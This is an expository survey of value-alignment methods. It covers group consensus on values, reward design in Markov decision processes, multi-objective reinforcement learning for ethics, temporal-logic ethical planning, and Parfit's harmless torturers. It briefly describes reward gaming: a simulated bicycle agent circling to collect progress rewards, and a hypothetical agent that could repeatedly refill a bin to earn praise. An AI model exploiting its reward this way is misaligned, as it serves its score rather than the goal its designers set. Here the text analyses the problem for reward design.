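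## Several agreements instead of one consensus

Femke and Jelle disagree about the reasons but want the same policy. When people want different policies, a consensus value system can describe a view that none of them holds. For example, in the Frisian consensus at p = 1, no value is relevant to any policy. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that people may cluster around several consensuses, and that a single one "might not be representative of any individual". Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest grouping people who interpret the values alike and computing a consensus for each group.

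A consensus that matches nobody's view can still work as a compromise if the people involved accept it. For example, two people who want the thermostat at 18 and 22 degrees may both be happy with 20. But the distance method gives people no way to refuse the consensus.

### Agents that link and adjust

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose a method that lets people set a limit. A software agent represents each person and holds her judgements, her priorities and two tolerances, which state how far she is willing to move on each. The agents then take these steps:

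1. Two agents link if the distance between their judgements is below both of their tolerances for judgements, and the distance between their priorities is below both of their tolerances for priorities.
2. Each agent moves its numbers towards those of its neighbours, meaning the agents it has links to, while its person's original answers pull it back.
3. The agents measure the distances again, drop links that have become too long and add new ones that are now short enough.
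4. They repeat this until the numbers settle.

By then all agents in a connected group hold the same numbers, which are the group's value system. An agent without links keeps its own.

For a single judgement x, the second step is

x_i(t+1) = P[ x_i(t) + ε · (sum over neighbours j of x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + β(t) · u_i′(x_i(t)) ]

The constant ε sets how far an agent moves towards its neighbours. The slope u_i′ of the person's utility pulls the agent back towards her original judgement, and P moves any number outside the scale to the nearest end. The step size β(t) shrinks towards zero, so neighbours eventually reach the same number, but it shrinks slowly enough for the original judgements to determine what that number is.

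The utility itself is

u_i(x) = −((x − x_i(0)) / (1 − w_i(v)))²

It is 0 when the agreement matches the person's original judgement, and it falls faster the higher the priority she gives the value. The four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing gave the car 7, 3, 3 and 1 for safety, with priorities for safety of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean score is 3.5, but if all four friends link, they agree on about 3.06. The second friend gives safety the highest priority, so she pulls the agreement towards her score four times as hard as the first friend would from the same distance.

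This keeps some of the information that separate averages lose. When Femke and Jelle gave their favoured values a priority of 0.65, averaging still led to waiting. With the utility above, clustering scores about 0.55 for both values and beats waiting, as both residents want. But this method can also overcorrect. If waiting scored 0.4 for both values, Femke and Jelle would both prefer to wait, since each scores clustering at only 0.3, but clustering would still rank above waiting under their agreement.

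The tolerances also offer less protection than they seem to. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an agreement as acceptable if it stays within each member's tolerance of her own value system. However, their linking rule compares the agents' current positions with each other, not with where they started. For example, five residents might have equal priorities and a tolerance of 0.6, and differ on only one judgement, where their answers are 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. If the agents move in small steps, the second resident's agent connects the first to the other three, and all five end up at 0.7, which is further than the first resident was willing to move. A final check against everyone's original answers would catch this.

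### Groups in Friesland and Europe

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measured the distances between all pairs of Frisian participants and gave everyone the same tolerances, based on the quartiles or the maximum of those distances. They did not ask the participants how far they were willing to move.

| Tolerance | Groups | Mean distance between members' judgements | Mean distance between members' priorities |
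|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |

At the lowest tolerance there was one large group and many small ones, often with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the division into eight groups, and used TOPSIS to rank the six policies for each. The policy of becoming an energy supplier for the whole country ranked first for one group and last for another.

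These rankings need some caution because the Frisian judgements record only relevance, so a policy can rank high for affecting many important values even if it harms them. The national supplier ranks first or joint first in three of the eight groups, yet Lera-Leri and colleagues report that participants gave it an average of only 4.71 points out of 100, the lowest of the six. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues do not give the groups' sizes, so those three groups may be tiny. They could test the rankings against the points that each group's members gave.

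The European countries form 11 groups at the lower quartile, two at the median and one at the upper quartile. In the two-group split, most of Eastern Europe joins Italy and Portugal in a bloc that puts religiosity first, while a mainly Western bloc puts permissiveness first. Judged by the standard of religiosity, same-sex parents score −0.62 in one bloc and 0.11 in the other. A consensus halfway between the blocs, at about −0.26, would not represent either bloc's judgment.

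Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues probably swapped the blocs' labels when they reported that the more religious bloc judges divorce and same-sex parents more favourably. In the country data that Lera-Leri and colleagues published, religious Georgia has strongly negative judgements of both, while Denmark, one of the least religious countries, has positive ones.

### How much of the improvement is automatic?

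Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues find that their agreements give people much higher utilities than the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues at p = 1 or p = ∞. Much of this difference follows from the set-up, because their method maximises this utility, whereas Lera-Leri and colleagues' distance method minimises something else. Even with only one group, the utility-maximising agreement must therefore have at least as high a total utility as any other single consensus.

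Dividing people into more groups also cannot lower the best achievable total, because every part of a divided group could keep the old agreement. If each person forms her own group, everyone has the maximum utility of 0 without having agreed with anyone else.

The comparison also leaves out p = 2, the closest competitor, which penalises squared distances too. Comparing one group with eight within the new method better shows what the groups add, because both use the same utility function. For judgements, the range of utilities hardly changed with eight groups, although more people had high ones. For priorities, eight groups removed many of the lowest utilities. Running an ordinary clustering algorithm with eight groups would be even more informative, as it might do just as well.

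The case for decentralisation is similarly incomplete. Agents that share their numbers only with neighbours don't have to send private answers to a central server, which matters in fields such as medicine. In these experiments, though, every agent could access every other agent at each step.

### Learning the groups from choices

The 2025 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infers groups from what people choose, so nobody has to write down a value system or a tolerance. Its data come from a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose nine times between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The three values are time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

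The algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and a separate set of priorities for each group. It assigns each traveller to the group whose priorities best predict her choices, adjusts the priorities and the shared meanings to fit the new groups, and repeats. Random changes to the groups help it avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. To choose the number of groups, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for value systems that predict their own members' choices well but make different predictions from each other. Using two groups scored best on this trade-off but predicted only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than a single value system for everybody did, so they chose three.

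| Group | People | Main priorities | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |
| All three groups | 388 | | 84.5% |
| One value system for everybody | 388 | Comfort 0.99 | 80.7% |

Some independent evidence suggests that these groups are real. The algorithm had no information about the purpose of the trips, but in the time group 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the cost group, 16% were going shopping, twice the overall share, and the average income was lower.

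The evidence that people share the meanings of the values is much weaker. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote the definitions themselves. For example, they defined a route with fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. The model learned to follow these definitions perfectly, but this doesn't show that the travellers would agree with them. In 28% of the choices, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. The definition of comfort didn't apply there, so the model could treat whatever best predicted the choice as comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why comfort dominates the single value system.

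They also fitted a single model, with no groups, to everybody's choices without requiring it to use the three values, and it predicted 96.4% of them. Most of the single value system's errors may therefore come from forcing choices into a weighted sum of three values rather than from differences between travellers, although some of the 96.4% could be memorisation if the model was scored on the same choices it learned from. The unrestricted model does not explain choices in terms of values, so a railway could not use it to find out which passengers would pay more for comfort.

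### Several principles in one consensus

People can also disagree about how to aggregate. The method of Salas-Molina and colleagues, which mixes several values of p, still returns a single consensus but lets it reflect more than one principle. Their forest-planning data show what this can achieve:

| Principles included | Mean disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 6 |
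| p = 2 | 1.20 | 4.57 |
| p = ∞ | 3.03 | 4 |
| p = 1 and p = ∞ | 1.13 | 4 |

The mixture keeps the largest disagreement as low as possible and raises the mean by only 0.08 above its minimum. The result for p = ∞ alone is misleading because, as with the European judgements, many solutions are equally good at p = ∞, and the solver happened to return one with a needlessly high mean. Adding p = 1 picks the one with the lowest mean among them.

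A city could use such a mixture when it wants to protect people with unusual views, if only to avoid arbitrary solutions. It would help the two European blocs less, because they differ in their judgements and priorities, and a consensus between them still lies somewhere in the middle, however many principles it combines.

### One decision for several groups

In their 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a separate way of acting for each group, which would suit a route planner that serves one traveller at a time. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if the groups live apart. This might work for home generation, but it can't settle whether Súdwest-Fryslân should supply the rest of the country, so the groups still need a way to decide together.

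They could bargain. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues object that negotiation scales poorly and often fails in large or divided populations, but they report no experiment on this. The objection about size is also weaker once there are eight groups to negotiate instead of hundreds of people. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash showed that a few plausible conditions single out the agreement with the largest product of gains, where each side measures its gain from what it would get if the talks failed. Here is an invented example with two groups:

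| Policy | First group's score | Second group's score | Product if failure gives 0 and 0 | Product if failure gives 0.4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Home generation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Nash's solution does not require comparing one group's scores with the other's, because doubling all of a group's scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But it depends on what happens without a deal. If the first group is fairly content with the present situation, it can hold out for home generation. People who urgently need a decision are in a weak position, which many would consider unfair. Somebody also has to speak for each group, and if an algorithm put the group together, its members may never have met.

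Voting between groups is simpler, but it can choose an unpopular policy, as the published Frisian rankings show. If each of the eight groups had one vote, becoming the national energy supplier would win. More groups rank it above each other policy than below it, except for leaving energy to the market, with which it ties four to four. Every other policy loses at least one of these comparisons. TU Delft reports that the vast majority of participants did not want the winning policy.

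Giving each group votes in proportion to its size would prevent tiny groups from deciding the outcome. But a group containing more than half of the people would win every vote, so recognising the other groups' value systems would make no difference to the decision. When everyone has taken part, it is hard to see why the council shouldn't count individual votes instead. Groups could be more useful for estimating what non-participants want, if the council knows which group each of them resembles.

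Bargaining and voting take the groups' value systems as given, but people who deliberate may change theirs. Liscio and colleagues describe a citizen whose estimated value system differs from society's. Her software agent asks her about the difference, which may reveal that the estimate is wrong or that the list of values leaves out something she cares about. She can then discuss any remaining difference with other people. Through such a discussion, Femke and Jelle could find out which of them is right about the cost of clustering, which an aggregation formula can't determine.

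Deliberation can be useful without producing unanimity. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean compared polls taken before and after organised discussions. Discussion brought people's preferences closer to the pattern that Moulin's theorem assumes, in which everyone places the options along the same line. Majority voting cannot produce Condorcet's cycles when preferences fit this pattern. Discussion had a larger effect on issues that had received little public attention, so it may have a weaker effect on a bitter local dispute about turbines.

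Abia Alonso and colleagues list the drawbacks: groups can drift into conformity or become more extreme, the result depends on who attends, and large numbers of people are unlikely to come. Liscio and colleagues add that online discussions without moderators are often poor. Moderation improves them, but large discussions need many moderators. *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes* (Mouter, Shortall and colleagues, 2021) points to another bias, which arises because offline meetings that require a lot of effort attract too many people who feel directly affected by the issue.

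Súdwest-Fryslân combined deliberation with a survey. A panel of 45 citizens helped draft the six policies before the consultation. According to TU Delft, a forum of residents then interpreted the results and wrote advice for the council, which approved the recommendations unanimously. Such a process can therefore end in a common decision, but without a similar municipality for comparison, nobody can tell how much the deliberation contributed. The survey also gave the forum evidence about people who might not have come to a meeting. For example, younger respondents were relatively positive about supplying energy to the rest of the country.

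## Measuring alignment over sequences of actions

A council carries out its chosen policy in steps, and some steps make things worse before later ones make them better. Suppose a Frisian village has an old overhead power line, and its landscape scores −0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The council can plant trees in front of the pylons, which raises the score to −0.4 and ends the project, or it can bury the line. Digging the trenches lowers the score to −0.9, but removing the pylons afterwards raises it to 0.3.

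| Plan | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant trees | +0.2 | none | 0.2 |
| Bury the line | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0.9 |

An agent that takes the best-aligned action at every step plants the trees, because 0.2 is better than −0.3, so it never reaches the state in which it could remove the pylons. An agent that adds up the changes along each path buries the line instead.

People who care less about later gains can discount them by multiplying a change one step later by a number γ between 0 and 1, a change two steps later by γ², and so on. Burying the line then scores −0.3 + 1.2γ, which beats 0.2 only if γ is above about 0.42.

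The required discount factor γ rises with the delay. If the pylons come down ten steps after the digging, γ¹⁰ has to exceed 0.42, so γ has to exceed about 0.92. A step could be a week or a year, so a discount factor of 0.9 has no definite meaning until somebody decides how long a step lasts. Discounting also conflicts with a suggestion by Sierra and colleagues that some people might want to give the distant future more weight.

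### What totals and averages leave out

In the power line example, each change is the difference between two scores for the landscape. If g(s) is the score of state s, then Prf(s, s′) = g(s′) − g(s), and along a path almost everything cancels:

[g(s₁) − g(s₀)] + [g(s₂) − g(s₁)] + … + [g(sₙ) − g(sₙ₋₁)] = g(sₙ) − g(s₀)

The score depends only on the first and last states. Burying the line scores 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9 whether the trenches stay open for a month or for twenty years, and it would score the same if the digging had lowered the landscape score to −1 in the meantime. Intermediate events can affect the result only if the final state includes a record of them.

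The "less inequality" reading of equality in Sierra and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has this form, since it subtracts the inequality after a round from the inequality before it. In their ten-round games, a norm's score therefore depended only on how unequal the players were at the start and after the tenth round. Severe inequality throughout the first nine rounds would not have lowered the score if the players had ended the tenth round equal. For a value of this kind, Montes and Sierra's later decision to score only final states makes little difference, because the average change and the average final score rank norms identically if all paths have the same start and the same length.

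The cancellation fails if losses count for more than gains. If every loss counts double, burying the line scores −0.6 + 1.2 = 0.6 instead of 0.9, and a deeper dip along the way would lower the score further.

The original path average divides by the number of steps, which causes a different problem. A path that gains 0.5 in one step averages 0.5, and a path that gains 0.9 in two steps averages 0.45, so the smaller improvement ranks first. With losses, the division favors longer paths to the same result. In the toy version of the Frisian decision, clustering the turbines immediately changes the landscape by −0.4. Scattering them first and consolidating them later changes it by −0.8 and then 0.4. Both paths end with the same turbines on the same site, but the first averages −0.4 and the second −0.2.

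Giving all paths the same length fixes this. If the council that clusters immediately then does nothing for one step, both paths average −0.2. But someone has to choose the length, and a short one makes the agent short-sighted again. When only the first step counts, planting trees once again ranks above burying the line.

### Markov decision processes

Most recent work on sequences uses a Markov decision process, which adds rewards and a discount factor γ to a transition system with probabilities. The reward R(s, a) is a number assigned to taking action a in state s, and it may also depend on the next state.

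"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a policy, in the economic rather than the moral sense, is the expected total of its discounted rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy with a high expected total through trial and error.

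To represent moral values, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in the 2026 paper with the two car routes, give each value its own reward function R_v. The alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of that value's rewards along it:

alignment of τ with v = R_v(s₀, a₀) + R_v(s₁, a₁) + … + R_v(sₙ, aₙ)

For a car trip, each road segment is a state, and the trip's alignment with sustainability is the negative of the total fuel burned. The reward can depend on the action as well as the state, so a lie can lower alignment even if nobody finds out.

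Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent value systems as weighted sums, so weighting the values at each step and adding up the results gives the same number as adding up each value along the path and weighting the totals. The agent therefore needs only one combined reward per step, and ordinary reinforcement learning methods work.

Unlike weighted sums, other ways of combining values can rank paths differently depending on whether they are applied at each step or to the totals. Suppose one path scores (1, 0) on two values in its first step and (0, 1) in its second, while another scores (0.4, 0.4) in both steps. A person who judges by the lowest-scoring value prefers the first path if she looks at the totals, which are (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). If she instead takes the lower score at each step and adds the results, she prefers the second path, which gets 0.8 while the first gets 0. She therefore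 has to decide whether she wants balance at every step or only over the whole path.

### An alignment reward that changes nothing

Rewarding progress without penalising setbacks can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Similarly, an agent that counted promotion but ignored demotion could scatter and consolidate wind turbines repeatedly, collecting 0.4 each time.

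Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that cannot have this effect. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. The extra reward for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the existing reward never changes which policies are best. The reason is another cancellation. Along an endless path, the discounted extra rewards add up to

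[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All policies that start from s₀ get the same bonus or penalty, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides on the paper that this also holds for nearly optimal policies.

Ng and colleagues wanted to speed up learning without changing what the agent should do, whereas a designer who adds a reward for alignment usually wants to change it. Such a designer might reward improvements to the landscape with γg(s′) − g(s), where g measures the landscape's state, but this reward has exactly the form of F. A planning program rewarded for saving the council money would therefore have the same best policy with or without it. If it were the program's only reward, every policy would be equally good, including one that ruins the countryside.

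For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent earns 0.9 for moving from a state with g = 0 to one with g = 1. But each later step in the better state earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The discounted sum of these penalties is −0.9, so they gradually cancel the reward for the improvement.

The result holds in two cases. In the first, the process never ends, g is bounded, and the reward and the total use the same γ, which is below 1. In the second, γ = 1 and every path eventually enters a single final state that has a potential of 0 and gives no further rewards.

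If a project stops after n steps, its total is γⁿg(sₙ) − g(s₀), so the agent has a reason to finish in a good state. In the power line example, the alignment reward affects the choice between planting trees and burying the line because the two options end in states with different scores. If the designer added a last step from every outcome to a common final state with g = 0, that step would cancel the difference.

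Even in a process that never ends, a small change to the formula restores the reward's influence. The plain difference g(s′) − g(s), without γ, splits into two parts:

g(s′) − g(s) = [γg(s′) − g(s)] + (1 − γ)g(s′)

The first part has no effect on the best policy, so the agent acts as if its reward were (1 − γ)g(s′), which is higher in better states. Scoring changes therefore leads to the same best policies here as scoring states. This resolves the concern that, when changes are scored, a car that stays safe and a car that stays wrecked both get 0 at each step. The wrecked car already received a negative score when it crashed, and with plain differences it never recovers that loss unless someone repairs it.

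*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a difference of potentials is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing else is known about the process. Any other alignment reward can change what the agent does in some environments, though not necessarily for the better.

### Rewards that make ethical behaviour optimal

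In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) designed a reward meant to change the best policy. Their example is the Public Civility Game, in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. The agent can carry the rubbish to a bin or throw it aside, which is faster but hurts another agent if the rubbish lands on it.

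They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a function that says how praiseworthy actions are. Breaking a norm earns −1, a praiseworthy action earns a positive reward, and everything else earns 0. An ethical policy never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible. The agent also has an individual reward for getting to work, and the method combines the two:

combined reward = individual reward + w × ethical reward

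The task is to find a weight w large enough to make every best policy an ethical one. With invented totals, it might look like this:

| What the agent does | Individual total | Ethical total | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the rubbish at the other agent | 15 | −1 | 15 − w |
| Throws it onto empty ground | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Carries it to the bin | 10 | 1 | 10 + w |

The bin comes first once w is above 3. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute such a weight automatically and guarantee that the agent will learn ethical behaviour if such behaviour is possible in the environment. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the approach to agents with several moral values.

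The guarantee depends on how well the designers define ethical behaviour. Because praise accumulates, an agent that could take rubbish out of the bin and put it back would have a reason to keep doing so, like the bicycle going round in circles. The designers would have to add a norm against this or praise each good deed only once. The problem does not arise in the published game because the agent meets one piece of rubbish.

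### Learning values from whole trajectories

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method requires someone to write down the norms and the praise. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in the car route paper, try to learn the value rewards from examples instead. Watching people who pursue a value well is not enough for this, because if they always choose option a over b and c, an observer learns that a is best but not whether b is better than c.

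They therefore use comparisons between pairs of trajectories, with a number y for how much better the first is by the standard of one value:

y = exp(first alignment) / (exp(first alignment) + exp(second alignment))

If two trajectories are equally aligned, the degree of preference is 0.5, and if the first one's alignment is higher by 1, it is about 0.73. The degrees matter because orders alone don't determine how to trade one value off against another. Training then adjusts a neural network's step rewards until their sums reproduce these degrees. If the match is exact and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned alignments differ from the true ones only by an added constant, which doesn't affect any comparison.

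In a second stage, the algorithm takes a person's observed behaviour and searches for the weights on the values that would produce it. It compares how often the person and a simulated copy take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights until the frequencies match.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages on simulated agents in two environments. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. Its values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives whatever the risk). Roadworld is a map of part of Shanghai with 714 road segments, and its drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

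The learned value rewards ranked at least 98.7% of random pairs of trajectories correctly in Firefighters and all of them in Roadworld. The second stage also recovered the agents' weights almost exactly in Firefighters, but sometimes did not in Roadworld. For one driver whose weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the algorithm inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The inferred weights still led to the same routes and ranked 95% of random pairs correctly. Fast roads also save fuel in this environment, so a driver who cares about fuel and a driver who cares about time behave alike.

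If a driver's fastest routes also use the least fuel, observing her choices can't show whether she values speed or saving fuel, however much data is collected. This hardly affects a program that plans her usual trips, but if the city opened a fast road that wastes fuel, the program might use the inferred weights to choose the wrong route for her.

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated agents actually maximised a weighted sum, their comparisons contained no mistakes, and the second stage had access to each agent's complete policy instead of a sample of its trips.

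The second 2026 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, on the value systems of societies, addresses a harder version of the task. Like the 2025 study of Swiss train travellers, it learns shared meanings for the values and groups of agents who weight them similarly, but it compares whole trajectories and also learns a policy for each group. During learning, agents see trajectories produced by the current policies and report which they prefer, both by each value and overall.

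This time the Firefighters environment had 15 agents with five value systems. The other environment had 28 agents with 14 value systems. In it, a car has to reach its destination (achievement), avoid harming pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy areas (comfort). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues discounted later steps in the car environment with γ = 0.99 because trips varied greatly in length.

The table compares the new method's results with those of two others, averaged over ten runs. "Comparisons predicted" is the share of an agent's overall preferences that its group's value system reproduces. "Shortfall" is the largest loss, across all weightings of the values, from using the groups' policies instead of those a standard algorithm found when given the true rewards.

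| Method | Firefighters: comparisons predicted | Firefighters: shortfall | Car: comparisons predicted | Car: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons, no further questions | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| Earlier method with questions, no learned groups | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |

In Firefighters (first row), the method without further questions predicted preferences almost as well as the earlier method with questions, but its policies performed very badly. Four fifths of the trajectories it learned from came from competent agents. A policy that maximises the learned reward can move far from those trajectories, into states where the learned reward is too high, and small errors add up over many steps. Testing only whether the model agreed with people's comparisons would not have revealed this problem.

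The new method also has weaknesses. In the car environment, its learned measure of comfort differed from the agents' on a quarter of the comparisons. In Firefighters, only 47% of the groups' policies were exactly optimal for some weighting, though most of the others came close. Sometimes two groups with different value systems ended up with the same policy. The agents were again simulated, so there was no limit on how many questions they would answer.

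### Values that belong to histories

Some values concern the pattern of a whole sequence of actions, which a sum of rewards can fail to capture. Suppose Femke and Jelle share a charging point for their cars and want to take turns. Over four evenings, they could charge in the order Femke, Jelle, Femke, Jelle or Femke, Femke, Jelle, Jelle. If the state does not record who charged last, the reward for each evening's use can depend only on who is charging. Both orders then get the same undiscounted total, even though Femke and Jelle take turns only in the first.

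One solution is to add the missing history to the state. If the state includes who used the charger last, a reward can favour alternation. But every value that depends on the past needs its own record, which multiplies the number of states.

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, instead write values as formulas about whole histories. They use linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

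- X p: p is true in the next state.
- G p: p is true from now on.
- F p: p is true now or at some later point.
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then.

"Never deceive" becomes G ¬deceive, where ¬ means "not". Taking turns requires two formulas. The first, G(Femke → ¬X Femke), means that whenever Femke charges her car, she does not charge it the next evening, and the second is the same formula for Jelle. Grandi and colleagues mention a robot that, in cold weather, closes outside doors immediately after opening them. This robot can't be judged by the final state alone, because the doors might be closed at the end after standing open all night.

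A lexicographic rule compares plans using values sorted into levels of priority. At the highest level where two plans differ, a plan ranks higher if it satisfies every value the other satisfies and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates at that level, neither ranks higher, so the ranking is not always a weak order. Counting the satisfied values at each level instead would make every pair of plans comparable.

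They illustrate this with a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, or it can sound a loud horn. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to do so without delay. Away from the operating theatre, the two plans compare as follows:

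| Condition | Ask, then move | Sound horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Never annoying | Satisfied | Violated |
| Reaches destination | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Arrives without delay | Violated | Satisfied |

No plan in this example satisfies all four conditions, a situation Grandi and colleagues call a moral conflict. What the robot does depends on where its goals rank among its values, a setting they call the robot's degree of morality. If the goals come last, the robot asks. If the delivery is urgent and the goals rank above not annoying people, it sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre the horn is dangerous, so the robot asks even when the delivery is urgent. The designers would have to make sure that the goals never rank above safety.

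The robot can explain its choice by naming the value that determined it. That explanation is easier to follow than a difference between two sums of rewards over fifty steps.

Comparing two plans is also quick. A computer works out the history that each plan produces and checks every formula against it, which takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding out whether a better plan exists is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. With five actions and 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion plans. Even detecting that the robot faces a moral conflict is PSPACE-complete. However, ordinary planning without values has the same worst-case complexity, so the difficulty does not come from the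 values.

A more serious limitation is that a history either satisfies a formula or violates it. If a robot cannot avoid deceiving someone, a plan with one lie and a plan with a hundred both simply violate G ¬deceive ("never deceive"). A reward of −1 for each lie would distinguish them, but would also let a large enough gain elsewhere outweigh a lie. One could combine the approaches by ranking "never deceive" first and using a count of lies to choose between plans that violate it. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their language is less suited to values that people satisfy by degrees. They also assume a single agent that knows its environment and the exact effect of every action.

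### Checking and choosing plans in other ways

Planners can also test a finished plan against different ethical theories. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, define three tests:

- Act-deontology permits a plan if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable state is better than the one it ends in.
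- The do-no-harm principle permits a plan if it causes none of the bad facts that are true at the end.

They apply these to the trolley problem, where a train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Letting the five die counts as −5 and saving them as 5, while letting the one die counts as −1 and saving that person as 1. Neither pulling the lever nor refraining is good or bad in itself.

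| Principle | Refrain | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Act-deontology | Permitted | Permitted |
| Utilitarianism | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Do no harm | Permitted | Forbidden |

Act-deontology permits both plans only because the model assigns 0 to pulling the lever. If a designer considered pulling it an act of killing and assigned it a negative number, act-deontology would no longer permit both plans.

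Only act-deontology evaluates every step. The other two tests depend on facts in the final state, so, like a sum of differences, they can miss what happened earlier. A robot that injured a patient and then healed her completely would pass the do-no-harm test, because the injury is gone by the end. It would violate a temporal formula such as G ¬injured, which requires that the patient is never injured.

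Krarup and colleagues use the tests mainly to explain the robot's choices. A user can ask why the robot chose one plan over another, and the program constructs the alternative and reports how the two differ ethically. In their user study, these explanations helped people understand which principle the robot was following.

*No Pizza for You* (Stephen Cranefield, Michael Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) takes the past into account without using rewards or formulas. As Sierra and colleagues describe the approach, an agent has a desired level of satisfaction for each value, and its actions raise or lower the current levels. The agent prefers the plan that achieves its goal and best moves the current levels towards the desired ones.

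In an invented example, a household agent plans dinner for someone who wants a pleasure level of 0.6 and a health level of 0.7. Pizza adds 0.3 to pleasure and subtracts 0.1 from health, while salad adds 0.1 to health. For each dinner, the agent adds up how far the resulting levels are from the desired ones, then picks the dinner with the smaller total.

| Evening | Pleasure and health before | Distance after pizza | Distance after salad | Choice |
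|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Pizza |
| Second | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | Salad |

An agent that gave both values equal weight and added up the changes would order pizza every night, since pizza adds 0.2 in total and salad only 0.1. With desired levels, how well-aligned a dinner is depends on what the person ate before. This seems right for pleasure and health, since people can have enough of either for now. It suits honesty less well, because few people think that a good record of telling the truth entitles an agent to lie.

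## Whether acts should be judged singly or as parts of sequences

People often judge an act by what comes before or after it. They put up with an open trench because the pylons will come down, and they think it fair for Jelle to use a shared charger tonight because Femke used it yesterday. Philosophers disagree about whether these are still judgements about single acts, or whether the whole series is sometimes what is right or wrong.

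### Harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can notice, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Each torturer now instead presses a button once, which turns every victim's switch by one step. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

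This suggests an argument that none of them acts wrongly:

1. A person's pain cannot get worse if she could not possibly notice the difference.
2. No victim could notice the difference that one press makes.
3. So no press makes anyone's pain worse.
4. A press could be wrong only by making someone's pain worse.
5. So no press is wrong.

A defender of single-act evaluation can deny the first premise, as Parfit does. If no press made a victim's pain worse, a thousand presses would leave her no worse off than at the start, which is absurd. Parfit thinks that people can mind a pain slightly more without noticing any change. On this view, each torturer inflicts a little more suffering on each of a thousand victims, and the total is as much as he used to inflict on one.

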